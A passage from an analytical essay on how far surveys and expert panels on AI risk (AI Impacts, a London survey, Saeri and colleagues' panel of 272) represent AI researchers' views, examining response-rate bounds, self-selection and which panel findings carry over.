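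By the same arithmetic, the median for the "extremely bad" outcome is fragile. Among respondents, 58 percent gave this outcome a probability of 5 percent or more. If less than about 49 percent of non-respondents would have done the same, fewer than half of all researchers would be at 5 percent or more, and the overall median would fall below 5. It might drop to 2 or 1 percent, because respondents favour round numbers. A nine-point gap between respondents and non-respondents would be quite ordinary in a survey that 85 percent of people did not answer.

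The survey supports the claim that many AI researchers see a substantial risk of disaster better than it supports any particular median. Among respondents, 38 percent gave disaster at least a 10 percent chance. For the share among all the researchers to be below a fifth, the share among non-respondents would have to be below 17 percent, less than half that of respondents.

An earlier survey suggests the median can move by that much. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked authors from two of the same conferences about the same five long-run outcomes, and 524 of 2,652 (20 percent) replied. Grace and colleagues report that the median for "extremely bad" in that survey was 2 percent. AI Impacts found 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The difference may come from timing, chance or who replied.

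The London survey has even wider limits. The 126 people who named existential risk are 0.1 percent of the authors invited, and about 96 percent of those invited either did not respond or gave no usable answer to that question. Without any assumptions about the missing answers, the share of invited authors who would name existential risk could be anywhere from 0.1 to 96 percent. It is very unlikely to be near the top of that range, since 97 percent of those who answered named something else.

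### The same test on the panel of 272

Saeri and colleagues could track replies from only 826 of the people they approached, of whom 163 completed the survey. If 60 percent of those 163 agreed on something, the share among all 826 could be anywhere from 12 to 92 percent, depending on the views of the other 663. Similarly, if the 163 had given dangerous capabilities an average chance of catastrophe of 21.5 percent, as the whole panel did, the average for all 826 could be anywhere from 4 to 85 percent. In practice, both ranges would be wider because panellists rated only the risks they knew about.

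For the panellists who came through the public form and professional networks, nobody can calculate any limits, because their response rate is unknown.

The team also could not have hidden the study's topic, because it needed people with experience of AI governance and risk. A researcher who found the whole subject overblown could decline for that reason. AI Impacts' vague invitation is the main justification for narrowing its range from 6–91 percent to something useful, and a Delphi panel on AI risk lacks that justification.

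Even if everyone invited had responded, the results would have covered only the opinions of 826 specialists in AI risk. Applying them to machine learning researchers in general means also assuming that the invited specialists represent the field. AI Impacts largely avoided this assumption by inviting published machine learning researchers directly. However, Mitchell objected that its list left out the main conferences on AI ethics, and it also missed researchers who don't publish.

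Groups that gather because of their interest in AI risk may give much higher estimates than the wider research community. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case, a survey of people who had come to an event at Harvard University about the danger from AI. The question was adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event began, the median answer was in the range from 40 to 60 percent, roughly ten times the 5 percent median among AI researchers, and the mean was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent. The organisers list several reasons for the gap besides self-selection: their audience was not made up of AI researchers, they had added a phrase to the question, they offered ranges instead of a blank box, and more than two years had passed between the surveys.

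### What carries over from a panel

Of a panel's results, its arguments carry over best to the wider community, because an argument's strength doesn't depend on how representative the person making it is. The wider field also appears to take some of the specialists' arguments seriously. AI Impacts showed respondents a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", which is close to what the panel of 272 rated as misalignment. In 2023, 54 percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Most did not think it more valuable to work on today than other problems, so they accepted the argument but not the urgency that specialists often attach to it.

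A panel's list of arguments may still be incomplete. In the London survey, 5.1 percent of researchers were most worried about hype and 5.4 percent about the public's misunderstanding of AI. Each of these shares was larger than the share who named existential risk, but neither concern is among the 24 risks that Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to rate.

The panels' broad rankings of concerns partly match those of the wider research community. Three groups each answered a different question about what concerned them, and their answers overlap.

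| Who answered | Question | Most common answers |
|---|---|---|
| 272 AI risk specialists, 2025 | Up to three risks that concern you most | Weapons and cyberattacks (27%), power centralisation (24%), disinformation (22%) |
| 1,345 AI researchers, 2023 | How much concern does each scenario deserve? | False information (86%), manipulation of public opinion (79%), dangerous groups making powerful tools (73%), authoritarian control (73%) |
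| 3,718 AI researchers, 2024 | The one thing that worries you most | Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) |

Malicious use of AI and false information rank near the top in all three. The results for power are less consistent. It ranked second among the specialists, and authoritarian control ranked high in the AI Impacts survey, but only 3.9 percent of the London respondents named the concentration of power. The panel's severity ranking, which put dangerous capabilities first, can't be compared with the views of the wider field because researchers there have not rated the same 24 risks on the same scale.

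The panel's views on responsibility also seem to match those of the wider research community. The panel of 272 gave developers of general-purpose AI and governments the most responsibility for addressing the risks. In the London survey, two thirds of respondents thought that those who build AI should be accountable for what it does. Respondents' tendency to agree with survey statements could have inflated that share, but it would have to be unusually strong to produce a two-thirds majority if most of the field disagreed. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a Pew Research Center survey in which 1,013 AI experts shared the public's wish for more regulation.

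Panels can also identify why people disagree, though they may miss disagreements that exist only outside the panel. In the adversarial collaboration, both sides expected AI to outperform people at nearly all mental work by 2100 but disagreed about when this would happen and what the consequences would be. Researchers in the wider field do not agree that AI will become so capable. In the London survey, which did not define artificial general intelligence, 51 percent thought it was inevitable, 24 percent disagreed and the rest were neutral. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 percent against 1 percent) and less likely to name hype (2 percent against 10 percent). In a survey of 475 members of Dietterich's association, which O'Donovan and colleagues also cite, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely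 to produce artificial general intelligence. Researchers in general therefore differ, as panellists do, in how capable they expect AI to become, but a panel of people who already expect very capable AI will spend little time discussing whether it is coming.

The panel's percentages are the results least likely to carry over to the wider research community. They depend on who joined the panel, and the differences between professional groups are large enough to reverse a majority. They also change with the definition of catastrophe and the wording of the question. Saeri and colleagues describe their probabilities as summaries of what the panel believed, not as calibrated frequencies.

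A panel's estimate can be close to the wider field's. The AI experts in the persuasion tournament gave a median of 3 percent for human extinction from AI by 2100, and the much larger AI Impacts survey found 5 percent for extinction or disempowerment within 100 years. Since the second question covers more outcomes, the two groups may have held nearly the same opinion. This comparison is possible only because AI Impacts surveyed the field. Nobody has run a matching survey for the 21.5 percent chance that Saeri and colleagues' panel gave to a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by 2030.
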